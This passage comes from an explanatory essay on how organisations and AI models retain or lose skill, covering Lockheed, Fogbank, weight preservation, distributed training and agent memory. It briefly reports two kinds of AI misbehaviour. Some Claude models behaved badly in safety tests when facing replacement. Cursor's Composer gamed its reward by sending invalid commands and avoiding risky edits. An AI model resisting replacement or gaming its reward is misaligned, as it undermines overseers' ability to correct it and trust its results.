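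This can happen without any individual worker forgetting anything. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and when orders recovered it often couldn't get the same people back. Its union contract made matters worse by letting senior workers move into better jobs when these became free and displace junior workers during layoffs. One vacancy might therefore lead to as many as ten people changing jobs. Experience also didn't transfer fully between versions of the plane. Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the tasks were common to the standard L-1011 and a shorter version introduced in 1978.

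Three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, think this account gives forgetting too much weight. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that they compared costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at its rival McDonnell Douglas, where two of them had worked. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. When the economists then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, which airlines sometimes repaired with parts from unfinished planes, forgetting played a much smaller role.

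The evidence from strikes is weaker than it looks, because strikers usually come back, while Benkard's explanation depends mostly on workers who leave for good or move to unfamiliar jobs. He had also tested whether a 1977 strike explained the rise in hours and found that it did not, and hours did not peak until 1980. The shortage of parts is a more serious rival explanation, but Kleiner and his colleagues had no data on shortages at Lockheed and had to use a substitute measure. Both sides accept that some forgetting happened, but a loss of 39 percent a year is probably best read as an upper estimate.

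### How the United States lost the recipe for Fogbank

The American government once lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material in its own nuclear weapons. Fogbank is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, reports that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The factory had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

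The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute material in case both failed. But the factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules. Work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when the agency moved the money elsewhere. The agency also put off the substitute until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

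In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It rushed to solve them but couldn't do so in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute, and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

GAO puts much of the blame on management and notes that the delay to the warhead almost exactly matched the delay to the factory. Because it had lost the knowledge, the agency thought it needed two years to relearn the process. It would have had two years if the factory had opened on time, but poor management left it with only one.

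*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, traces the problem with the new material to a missing impurity. One of the raw ingredients had originally contained it, but modern purification removed it, and without it the finished Fogbank had the wrong properties. The people who made the original material had not known that the impurity mattered, so even better records might not have mentioned it. Strictly speaking, this wasn't tacit knowledge, because the workers had no skill in managing the impurity and the old process just happened to leave it in.

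The loss wasn't permanent. In a reply reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said it had solved all its production problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that people had used the loss of Fogbank as an argument for designing new warheads, when the agency only needed to make recovery a priority. That seems fair about the outcome, although a government with nuclear laboratories could afford a search that most organisations could not.

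### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

Before the trouble with Fogbank, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons altogether. They were replying to the common view that disarmament can't last because nobody can uninvent the bomb. They accepted that the physics would stay in the textbooks, but argued that designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which would disappear if designers stopped working and trained no successors. Anyone who wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent much of it.

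Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, sets out the historical evidence. Physicists in the Manhattan Project expected that once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium, turning it into a bomb would be fairly easy. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its job would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

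In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Several British scientists had worked on the original bomb, but Britain's attempt to copy it took even longer and produced a noticeably different design.

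These cases show that a detailed description is not enough, but they don't show how much of the delay was due to missing tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge took a massive effort. Their interviews with American weapons designers are more direct evidence that tacit knowledge matters. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet insisted that these could not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

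The two sociologists acknowledge that someone willing to take short cuts might still build a crude bomb fairly quickly. They also regard lasting disarmament as mainly a political problem. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger process that includes dismantling the materials and institutions a weapons programme needs. Fogbank supports both the argument and these limits. The agency had to rediscover something, but it managed to do so within a decade because it had money, staff and a reason to try.

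### What exact copying protects

A model's weights can preserve the kind of skill that died with the Polar Inuit elders, without anyone having to put it into words, practise it or find a pupil for it. Copying would also have avoided the Fogbank problem, because an exact copy keeps even the features that nobody knows are important. Copies can also sit idle for years without losing any skill, whereas Lockheed's workforce seems to have lost experience each month.

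This also means a dangerous skill may never fade. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them, and the developer can't get them back. If the model could help someone build a weapon, it would still have that ability after the experts retired. MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope depends on knowledge that exists only in people, so their argument weakens as a model learns more of that knowledge. But the model would first have to acquire the skill, and much of what weapons designers know may never have been in any text it could train on.

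### What happens to retired models

A skill stored in weights can still become unavailable, because developers keep retiring old models. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says the company has usually announced a model's retirement about a year after releasing it. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

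OpenAI plans to shut down developer access to the original GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on 11 December 2026. It normally gives developers at least six months' notice for generally available models. When it shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers have fine-tuned. A firm that has fine-tuned a model on its own data can therefore lose the use of it through a decision the firm had no part in. The firm still has the data and can train a newer model, but it will have to test the result again. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

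A company can withdraw a model from use without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety tests in which some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeated the pledge in Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should think and behave.

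The pledge costs the company little, since a two-terabyte file is cheap to store. Its main weakness is that it lasts only as long as the company does. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic should also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. Keeping a model in use is a much bigger commitment. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

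OpenAI's retirement schedule covers access to models but includes no commitment about their weights, which some users want. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a campaign to save GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it no longer develops. He did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe.

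### What the weights leave out

Even well-preserved weights need hardware and software to run. Chips and software libraries change every few years, so a future engineer may have to rewrite the program that runs an old model. This is manageable if the model is well documented. Andrej Karpathy's project *llm.c* (2024) implements GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about a thousand lines of C code. The weights of a secret model would be much harder to revive if its owner had lost the configuration or the tokenizer. The rewritten program might also round numbers differently, so the revived model could differ slightly from the original.

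A frozen skill also goes out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on text written after their training data ended. The models predicted this text less well than text from the training period, and the later the text, the worse they did. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but updating them with new text helped. A search tool can supply recent facts, but it won't necessarily correct old habits, such as writing code in a style that programmers have since abandoned. A human expert who keeps working picks up many of these changes.

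The weights also don't contain everything people need to know to make another model. Some of that knowledge is in code and papers, but some is still in the judgement of the people who run the training. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, along with a paper by Zhang and colleagues. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. At times the model's predictions suddenly got worse, and the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint and use smaller training steps. The team recorded some of this experience in the logbook for others to use, but such detailed records are unusual, and companies have commercial reasons to keep theirs secret.

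A developer that lost its training staff would at first be better off than the nuclear agency was. In another refurbishment programme, for the B61 bomb, GAO found that the agency could not produce a substitute for one critical material and had to reuse the original, some of it from decommissioned bombs. That supply was limited, while a developer could copy its existing models as often as it liked. It could also fine-tune them and use them to help with training. But it might still have trouble building a better model from scratch until a person or a model had relearned how to run the training.

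## Many copies learning at the same time

Copying a finished model spreads its skill without adding to it. In the pooling that Hinton describes, copies average their weight changes while the model is still learning. Developers already train every large language model this way. The trillions of tokens in Patel's comparison are what a model needs even with pooling, so pooling can't be counted as a further advantage that offsets the data gap.

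### One round of averaging

All the copies begin a round with the same weights. Each reads its own share of the data and uses backpropagation to calculate a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The copies exchange gradients over a fast network and take the average. Each then moves its weights a small step in the opposite direction. Because they all make the same change, they start the next round identical again. As a formula,

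w_new = w_old − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

w stands for the weights, g₁ to g_R are the gradients from the R copies, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight, w, and predicts an output by multiplying the input by w. Three copies start at w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, and each sees one example. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error (the prediction minus the correct output) times the input.

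| Copy | Input | Correct output | Prediction | Gradient | New weight if it learned alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.1 |

The average gradient is −1, so the weight in all three copies moves to 1.1. A single machine that processed all three examples before changing its weight would also arrive at 1.1, so this form of pooling just divides one learner's work among many machines.

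Engineers call this data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes it as the outermost level of parallelism in standard pretraining. The data used for one update are called a batch, and batches have become very large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a recent model on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). That makes about 447,000 updates, each averaged across roughly half as much text as Patel's figure for a whole childhood.

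Using many copies saves time. If each update took ten seconds, 447,000 updates would take 52 days. With a hundredth as many copies, each doing the same amount of work per update, training on the same 45 trillion tokens would need a hundred times as many updates and take 14 years.

### The critical batch size

Developers can't shorten training indefinitely by adding copies. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) explain why in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. A batch is a sample of the data, so its average gradient only estimates the gradient over all the data. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each update much more useful. The estimate from a very large batch is already accurate, so doubling that batch takes twice as much computation to produce almost the same update.

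They derive the improvement in loss from one update as

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

B is the batch size, and ΔL_max is the improvement from an update with a perfectly accurate gradient. B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. When B equals B_noise, an update achieves half of ΔL_max.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of updates S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given loss:

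(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest updates that could ever be enough, however large the batch. E_min is the fewest examples that could be enough, however many updates they take. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Since E = B·S, the relation can be rearranged as

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)  and  S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

At the critical batch size, both bracketed terms equal 2, so the run takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. This satisfies the original relation, because (2 − 1)(2 − 1) = 1.

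Suppose a model needs at least one trillion tokens and at least 100,000 updates to reach its target. Its critical batch size is then 10 million tokens.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 million |
| 10 million | 2 trillion | 200,000 |
| 100 million | 11 trillion | 110,000 |

Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens makes the run 5.5 times shorter and uses 82 percent more data. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining time by less than half and uses 5.5 times as much data. According to this relation, adding copies always increases the amount of data a slow learner needs.

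McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the video game Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Its size ranged from tens of thousands of examples for one image dataset to millions of moments of play for Dota.

### Measurements on language models

The noise scale has proved a poor guide to this limit for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly on two Allen Institute for AI models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They took checkpoints from different stages of training, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The noise scale underestimated that batch size by several orders of magnitude.

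The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models. The team then trained a model with 1 billion weights, starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice. The model reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43 percent fewer updates.

In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data and does not depend on model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had found nearly the same exponent with a different setup and a stricter definition, under which training at the critical batch size takes 20 percent extra data instead of 100 percent.

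A learner that has to read 100 times as much data can use batches about ten times larger, but it still has to make ten times as many updates one after another. Copies can therefore take on much of the extra reading, but not all of it.

The classic relation also wrongly implies that the smallest possible batch always uses data best. Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 610 million weights on a fixed amount of text and got the lowest loss, 2.563, with batches of 252 sequences. Batches of 63 gave 2.579 and batches of 8,064 gave 2.891. Because the loss was only slightly higher when batches were too small, they still consider the relation a decent fit.

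Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the relation fails more seriously under a now common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run. At first, smaller batches reached a given loss with less data, as the relation predicts, but later larger batches needed less. Their explanation is that the most data-efficient batch size grows as the loss falls. They tested models with up to 1 billion weights.

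Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, deals with the flaw by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula into two, one for batch size and one for the number of updates:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here E is again the loss that no model can remove, N is the number of weights, M is the batch size in tokens and K is the number of updates. If the total number of tokens, D = M·K, is fixed, a larger M lowers one penalty and raises the other, so the best batch size lies in between. Schaipp's fit puts it at about 0.67 · D^0.566. For 45 trillion tokens this gives 36 million, while an older formula from DeepSeek, which Schaipp lists for comparison, gives about 210 million. DeepSeek's actual batch size of 100.6 million tokens falls between the two. Neither formula is based on runs of that size, so it is hard to tell how much data, if any, such a batch wastes.

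The design of the model may help. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses eight of 256 experts for each token, so each expert receives about 3 percent of the batch. With a batch of 100 million tokens, each expert would receive only about 3 million.

Far fewer copies can usefully learn in parallel when the dataset is small. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights trained many times over on the same one billion tokens. It did best with batches of about 260,000 tokens, and batches four times larger gave a worse loss. Pooling therefore helps least when data is scarce, which is also when a slow learner most needs help.

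### Copies that synchronise rarely

Averaging after every update requires very fast connections, and one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others. Developers who want to spread training over several sites therefore let each copy make many updates on its own before averaging.

The idea goes back to federated averaging, which Google researchers published in 2017 as a way to train a shared model while people's data stays on their phones. Each device trains for several steps, and a server averages the resulting weights. With one plain step per round, this is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With more steps, the copies' weights drift apart. If the three copies in the earlier example trained alone until each fitted its own training example perfectly, their weights would be 3, 1 and 2. The average is 2, but the weight that fits all three examples best is 1.5. Real copies drift far less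 when each trains on a large random sample of the same text.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method to language models as DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each copy makes H updates on its own, and the system then calculates how far the copies have moved on average:

Δ = average of (w_old − w_r) over all copies r

DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, so each round continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This works much better than subtracting Δ from the old weights, which would only average the copies. Since the copies communicate once every H updates, traffic falls by a factor of H.

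*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports small experiments on averaging copies of a model less often during training. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With two copies, perplexity was 34.1 when they were averaged after every update, 35.4 when they were averaged every 128 updates and 36.4 every 512. With four copies, perplexity was lower with averaging every 128 updates than after every update (33.3 against 34.1), so differences of about one point may be partly chance.

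Adding copies has a more consistent drawback. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the established finding that DiLoCo models get worse as more copies share the same total data. One cause is that each copy works with a smaller, noisier batch. Another is that modern training programs rescale gradients before using them, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling afterwards. Suppose three copies calculate gradients of 4, −1 and −1 for some weight, and the program keeps only the sign. Averaging first gives 0.67, which is positive. Taking the signs first gives 1, −1 and −1, whose average is negative, so the weight moves the wrong way.

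Belilovsky and colleagues found that methods that spread the noise evenly over all directions reduce the loss of quality. With 96 copies, the degradation relative to ordinary training was up to 6 percentage points smaller than with existing methods. The gap narrowed as models and datasets grew.

Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes the copies wait for each other. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while training continues. A central program merges whatever has arrived, and copies that have processed more data count for more. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth in simulations with eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary training. In a real run, Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

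Training with decoupled copies hardly changed the model's quality. For a model with 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens of data, the average score on text benchmarks was 69.8 with eight decoupled copies and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image benchmarks, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. Some waiting is still necessary. In a test that mixed faster and slower chips, merging as soon as one copy was ready cut the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for the others brought it back to 37.0.

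Douillard also says that when hardware fails often, Decoupled DiLoCo spends 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 27 percent for conventional training, which stops whenever a chip fails. The technical paper includes a fairer baseline, which continues without the failed chips and spends 58 percent of its time on useful work. The paper compares quality only for models with up to 9 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

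Other groups have reduced the traffic in different ways. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies how long the copies train between averages. In *SPICE* (2026), each copy exchanges a small share of its weights directly with several others, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows. The most ambitious test so far may be *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights. Anyone could join or leave the training over an ordinary internet connection, and participants earned rewards for the updates they contributed. The finished model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. However, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the method behind it, compares it with models such as Meta's LLaMA-2, from 2023. The result is therefore stronger evidence that such training works than that it can match the best centrally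 trained models.

### How a research community pools its findings

Scientists also explore in parallel, but they exchange conclusions. A laboratory might spend a year on an experiment and publish a few pages, and readers must then work out what to change in their thinking or methods. Collins's laser builders couldn't do so from papers alone. Copies of a model can pool what they have learned without first reaching a conclusion or putting it into words. In DeepSeek's run, they did this about 447,000 times.

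CEOInterviews quotes Hinton calling the averaging process "very democratic", because every copy's proposed change counts equally. If one copy out of a thousand comes across something important, its change is averaged in at a thousandth of its strength, so the lesson may need many repetitions to take hold. By contrast, a scientist who reads a paper about one decisive experiment can give up a theory the same day. Scientists can also check a surprising claim and reject it, whereas simple averaging includes misleading examples along with good ones.

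Pooled copies are more like a research community when they learn by trial and error. The Dota agent that McCandlish and colleagues studied learned from tens of thousands of games running at once, so different copies could try different moves. But the copies shared adjustments to their weights, and had no way to pass on suggestions about which experiment to try next. Research groups exchange such suggestions constantly, which saves them from repeating each other's work. This may partly explain why a community of a few hundred specialists can make progress on a problem with very few experiments, while pooled copies need so many examples.

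## What one deployed copy learns and whether the others get it

When training ends, the copies of a model stop pooling what they learn. Developers release the model with its weights frozen, so answering users doesn't change them. A released model can still learn within a conversation, because each token it writes depends on the text before it. If a user corrects a mistake or explains how their firm formats invoices, the model will usually act on it. But that knowledge exists only in the text of the conversation and is lost afterwards unless somebody saves it.

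The same is true of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that handles a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes in tomorrow. They explain that updating the weights requires training equipment and a new round of performance and safety tests, and may damage existing skills.

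Continual learning means getting better with experience while keeping earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses it in a formula that amounts to

(w_new, s_new) = U(w_old, s_old, e)

w stands for the weights, s for anything the system saves outside them, e for the new experience, and U for whatever procedure does the updating. In an agent with frozen weights, only s can change. Experience can reach other copies by four main routes, two of which change w and two of which change s.

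| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Time until other copies have it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in later training | Sessions that the developer may use | A new model | Usually months | Most one-off lessons |
| Frequent retraining | Users' reactions to the model's work | Slightly different weights | Hours | The reasons for the reactions |
| Saved memories | Records of past work, or lessons the model draws from them | Text to read before or during later tasks | Almost none | Details that the summary omits |
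| Skill files | Instructions, usually from an expert | Files that any copy can open | Almost none, once written | Whatever the expert can't put into words |

### Retraining on what users do

A developer that trains on logs first selects sessions that it is allowed to use and that look instructive, so most of what happened never reaches the new model. The developer's staff also learn from the logs. Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, realised that its agent had no efficient tools for finding where a piece of code was defined. It added such tools to the editor and the training setup, then retrained the model.

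Most companies release a new model only every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They work at Cursor, another maker of a code editor, which retrains much more often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

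0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 percent. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to send out a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer is a Cursor model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the result for new faults, and releases it. In a comparison with the existing model, the updated model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies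 fell by 3.13 percent.

This is close to the pooling Hinton describes, but real users supply the experience. A single interaction teaches the model little here too, because the team says the feedback is noisy and progress requires large batches. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Few products have so many users reacting so quickly.

### Work that is hard to score

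Even in programming, users' reactions are an imperfect measure of success. GitHub originally designed its Copilot assistant to get as many suggestions accepted as possible. According to its *The road to better completions*, the company later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to measure how much of the accepted text stayed in the final code.

Composer's training twice rewarded the wrong behaviour. At first, the system discarded any example in which Composer sent a tool an invalid command, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The team corrected the reward both times, and argues that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in a simulated test.

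Longer tasks give less frequent feedback and make it harder to tell which of the model's actions contributed to the result. Cursor says this is a growing problem now that a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In other professions, feedback may take much longer. It might take years of use to show whether a building's design works, and the client's satisfaction on the day of delivery is a poor substitute for that evidence.

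### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining can also damage what a model already knows. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a drop in performance on earlier data or tasks when a model trains on new data. It happens because different tasks share the same weights. Researchers demonstrated it in small networks in 1989.

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which start at zero, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the inputs x₁ and x₂. In the first task both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. Training raises the two weights equally until both are 1. In the second task the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct output is again 2. Only w₁ affects this prediction, so training raises w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now gets the second task right but predicts 3 on the first. Weights of 2 and 0 would solve both tasks, and training would reach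 them if engineers kept mixing in examples of the first task, a method called replay.

So although idle weights lose nothing, a network can forget a great deal while it learns something else.

Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much worse a model with 1.5 billion weights did when it learned from five specialist models in turn rather than together. The specialists covered logic, mathematics, code, safety and following instructions. Averaged over 14 tests, the model taught in turn scored 6.2 points lower. Qiu then replayed old questions at each stage and trained the model to answer them as it had at the end of the previous stage. This recovered about 5.8 points without needing the earlier specialists.

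Replay has drawbacks. In Qiu's experiments, better retention came with a lower score on the newest subject. The number of replay steps also grows quickly, because each stage had seven for every earlier subject. Five subjects took 70 steps in total, but fifty would take 8,575. Developers may also no longer have the old data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, notes that factories often can't keep all their sensor data. In a study of 25 product configurations at Bosch over five years, continual learning methods still cut cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. However, predicting when machines need maintenance is a much narrower problem than a chatbot faces.

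How a model learns also affects how much it forgets. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained several models on mathematics, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning. A model with 8 billion weights trained on worked solutions gained 16.0 points in mathematics and lost 2.8 on general tests. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.1 points and its general score rose slightly. Reinforcement learning, which uses answers the model wrote itself, also changed the model's predictions on other subjects far less. These results suggest that forgetting is manageable over one update or a few, but a model that learned on the job would need thousands.

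### Memories that the model writes for itself

Saving text outside the weights avoids this kind of forgetting. Tablan and his co-authors, whose company develops a shared memory system, tested it on 97 simulated requests from bank customers. An agent went through the full set of requests four times, and after each attempt it could save a short rule for handling similar situations.

Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without the memory. With the memory, its success rate rose to 10.3 percent when the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0 percent when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 percent when it too saw the correct actions after a failure.

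The rules helped mainly when the same request came back. By the end of the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other requests, yet success on first attempts was about the same as without a memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each request depends on its own rule. The feedback was also always correct, unlike real customers' feedback.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested learning on 20 new text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents played each game five or ten times without any change to their weights. When the researchers deleted the record of earlier attempts, Kimi K3 gained only 0.3 points between its first and last attempts. It gained 16.9 points when it could read complete records of its earlier attempts, and between 2 and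 15 points with four methods that condensed those records into lessons or instructions. Complete records had no such advantage with Claude Opus 5.

GPT-6 Astra, using a coding program that let it keep files, gained 23.8 points, compared with 21.6 for the top-scoring human player. The human comparison is rough because the researchers chose the players with the highest peak scores. Even so, current models can learn a small, unfamiliar system from a few attempts. Patel's data gap is much less visible here because the model builds on its earlier training. But what it learns stays in the text, and every copy has to read that text again before using it.

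Memories also deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. The model revised its notes after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. After repeated rounds, its accuracy with those notes fell from 100 to about 54 percent. Notes that it wrote in one go from all the solutions did not lower its accuracy. The repeated rewriting merged unrelated puzzles and turned narrow lessons into general rules, much as advice degraded along Morgan's chains of toolmakers.

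More freedom to manage the notes did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40 percent on such puzzles without a memory, rose to 58 percent as its notes built up, and then fell to 48. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 to 80 percent and then fell to 68. A memory can also supply a lesson where it doesn't apply. In an example from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a shared memory holds a rule for repairing one kind of programming error and later supplies it for a different kind.

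The *Continual Learning Exam* tests whether agents can build on experience in realistic office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, each a new assignment in the same job. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code program, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and finished 23.3 percent of the tasks. It had a second try at each level after feedback on the first. These scores depend on the difficulty of the work as well as the ability to learn, and an agent that fails one level forfeits the rest of that task.

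*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that agents cannot yet reliably improve with experience over long deployments. That seems right for the end of 2026, although agents do improve a lot over a few attempts. Developers are interested in the problem. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript, unconfirmed by DeepSeek, in which the company's founder calls continual learning central to its research.

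### Skill files

A skill file is a written procedure for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples attached. Any compatible agent can open it, so it works much like a technical manual. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written files on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The largest gain was 28.8 points, in natural science. Software engineering gained less, 11.6 points, perhaps because models learn more about programming during training.

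Files that the agents wrote for themselves before attempting a task lowered the pass rate by 8 to 12 points. The agents lost time writing the files, sometimes failed to open them, and sometimes followed mistakes they had confidently written down. Tablan's agents wrote their rules after an attempt, when they had something new to record.

Models can also have trouble finding the right file. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, collected about 34,000 files from public sources. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4 percent of tasks when it was given the purpose-written files and told to read them. It passed 40.1 percent when it had to find those files in the collection, 38.4 percent when the collection did not include them, and about 35 percent without any files. Two other models did slightly worse with the collection of general files than with no files.

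*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skill files worked by keeping the agent to a steady procedure in 65.7 percent of the cases it classified, and by supplying missing facts in only 4.5 percent. A bad file can cause the same mistake in every agent that reads it. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier round of SkillsBench in which files lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

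### Privacy, contracts and poisoned data

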